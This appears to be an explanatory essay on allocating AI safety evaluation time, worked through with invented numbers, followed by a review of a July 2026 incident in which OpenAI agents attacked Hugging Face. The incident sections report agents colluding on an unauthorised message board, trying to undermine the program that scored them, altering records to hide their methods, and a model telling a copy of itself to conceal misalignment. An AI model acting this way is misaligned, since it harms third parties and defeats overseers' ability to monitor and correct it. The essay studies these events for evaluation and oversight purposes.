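The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has 45 days and nine risk areas, and each area has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If an area has a flaw, the evaluator has a 30% chance of finding it in five days and an 80% chance in 15 days.

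With five days on each of nine areas, the evaluator finds 9 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.27 flaws on average. With 15 days on each of three areas, the evaluator finds 3 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24. The two plans are nearly equal, and the second would need a detection rate of 90% to match the first.

A third plan is to screen every area for one day, then spend 15 days on each of the two that look worst. This takes 39 days and leaves six for retests or surprises. If the screening is good enough that each chosen area has a 30% chance of a flaw, the evaluator finds 2 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.48 flaws on average. If the screening is uninformative, the chosen areas have the same 10% chance as the rest, and the average falls to 0.16.

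| Plan | Days used | Flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Five days on each of nine areas | 45 | 0.27 |
| 15 days on each of three areas | 45 | 0.24 |
| Useful screening, then 15 days on each of two areas | 39 | 0.48 |
| Useless screening, then 15 days on each of two areas | 39 | 0.16 |

The staged plan beats the broad review when the chosen areas' chance of a flaw, *p*, satisfies 2 × *p* × 0.80 > 0.27, so *p* must be above about 17%. The screening doesn't have to be very good to achieve this, because a warning sign raises the chance from 10% to 17% if it is about 1.8 times as common in flawed areas as in sound ones. The sign must be nearly four times as common to raise the chance to 30%. A day of screening that flags 60% of flawed areas and 16% of sound ones would do this, flagging about two of the nine areas on average.

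Deep tests may work less well than the example assumes. If the model recognises some of the tests and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, the staged plan finds only 0.30 flaws, even with useful screening. The chosen areas would then need a 27% chance of a flaw to match the broad review, assuming the model's awareness of being tested does not affect the broad review's 30%.

If the evaluator screens mainly by reading documents, a developer with polished documents and poor practice will pass every round. The evaluator could guard against this by occasionally testing a randomly chosen area that passed the screening and recording how often such areas contain flaws. UK AISI's optstop software helps with a similar decision within a test. It keeps running trials where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

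The plans also differ in what the evaluator can conclude after finding nothing. If the evaluator spends five days on an area and finds no flaw, the chance that it has one falls from 10% to about 7%. After 15 days without finding a flaw, the chance falls to about 2%. A company deciding whether to release a model with strong hacking skills would probably prefer that the evaluator spend 15 days on hacking, even if six other areas went unexamined.

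### When some flaws are much worse

So far, all flaws in the example have counted as equally serious. Suppose instead that a flaw in one of the nine areas would do ten times as much harm as a flaw in any other. That flaw would then score 10 points and the others 1 point each.

The broad review now finds flaws worth 0.10 × 0.30 × (10 + 8) = 0.54 points on average. Deep tests of the severe area and two others find flaws worth 0.10 × 0.80 × (10 + 1 + 1) = 0.96 points. Targeted testing finds fewer flaws but prevents more harm, and it is the better choice whenever the severe flaw is more than 1.6 times as bad as the others.

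The staged plan can also account for severity if the evaluator always tests the severe area and uses the screening only to choose the second one. The severe area contributes 0.10 × 0.80 × 10 = 0.80 points. The second area adds 0.24 if the screening is useful, for a total of 1.04, or 0.08 if it is useless, for a total of 0.88. Poor screening lowers the total less here because the evaluator already knows where most of the potential harm is.

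But if the evaluator is wrong about that, and the severe area is one of the six that the targeted plan leaves out, the evaluator finds only 0.24 points with that plan and still finds 0.54 with the broad review. A broad review therefore makes more sense when people disagree about which danger is worst, or when the ranking comes mainly from the developer under review.

### Had anyone anticipated the Hugging Face attack?

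The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful check on these arguments because METR had assessed OpenAI both broadly and in depth shortly before it. The attack was larger than it first appeared. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that an investigation by METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face recovered records of around 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

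METR warned in its May report that agents could plausibly operate without permission. It came even closer to anticipating the attack in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where it noted that OpenAI had reported more attempts by the model to deceive or get around restrictions, including attempts to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

But METR called these reports "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI could catch catastrophic misalignment. It reasoned that since OpenAI had detected and disclosed these incidents, it would probably catch more worrying tendencies too. METR published this on 26 June, and the attack began 13 days later. OpenAI was slow to discover the attack, which weakens METR's inference, because a company can catch many small incidents and still miss a large one in a place it isn't watching. However, METR was writing about tendencies such as systematic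 power-seeking, whereas the agents attacked Hugging Face in connection with a test. METR had also said that an evaluation before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring.

METR had focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. More days on the same tests would probably not have prevented the attack, because testing one agent at a time would not show what hundreds of agents would do with a shared message board.

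One OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while", according to CNAS (2026), a security think tank. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* cites media reports that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to such incidents. A broad review with private interviews might have uncovered this information. Reviewers might also have asked whether anyone monitored large test runs in real time. But UK AISI, whose job includes testing models, had overlooked the same precaution in its own tests that month, so an outside reviewer could easily have overlooked it too.

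### Starting from an incident

After the attack, METR proposed better incident records and also proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst incidents. The researchers would first establish what happened, including which models took part, what safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, asking, for example, whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

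A full investigation requires deep access. Investigators would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests doing narrower ones first to give the public basic facts sooner.

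METR and Redwood's own investigation at OpenAI was one of these narrower ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had been explicit about this. METR's account of its scope, reposted by beSpacific (2026), shows how much it left out:

| | METR's proposal for a full investigation | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |
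| Models | Run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Period | Include similar incidents during training | Mostly 7 to 13 July, without earlier training incidents |
| Causes | Trace the behaviour to training and deployment | Outside the scope |
| Remedies | Judge whether planned fixes address the cause | Outside the scope |

Even this short investigation corrected an important mistake in early accounts, which said the agents were stealing answers to a test. In a passage quoted by Platformer, Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that most of the agents attacking Hugging Face wanted information about the program that scored them, so they could find better ways to undermine it. OpenAI could have secured every answer without removing this motive. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers warned that stronger security alone won't prevent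 similar incidents as agents become more capable.

After an incident, an evaluator knows where to look. In the invented example, an area that has just produced a serious incident has close to a 100% chance of a flaw, so an evaluator who spent 15 days there would find it about 80% of the time. An evaluator could keep the staged plan's six spare days for investigating incidents, the same amount of time METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. A full investigation on METR's model would take most or all of the 45 days, so it needs separate funding and staff.

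Evaluators can't rely on incidents alone, because some serious harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, may happen without a smaller incident first. Investigators also need reliable records, and TechSpot reports that agents in the Hugging Face attack experimented with altering their records to hide how they had completed tasks. CNAS warns that developers may not report every incident they identify. In an article covered by Common Dreams, two experts argue that no American government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an attack. As far as they know, everyone who examined this one needed OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups like METR.

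Investigators can use what they learn from one incident to test the next model. After Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, UK AISI began testing in simulations whether models would do something similar. It reported in September that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions of this kind more often than OpenAI's previous models.
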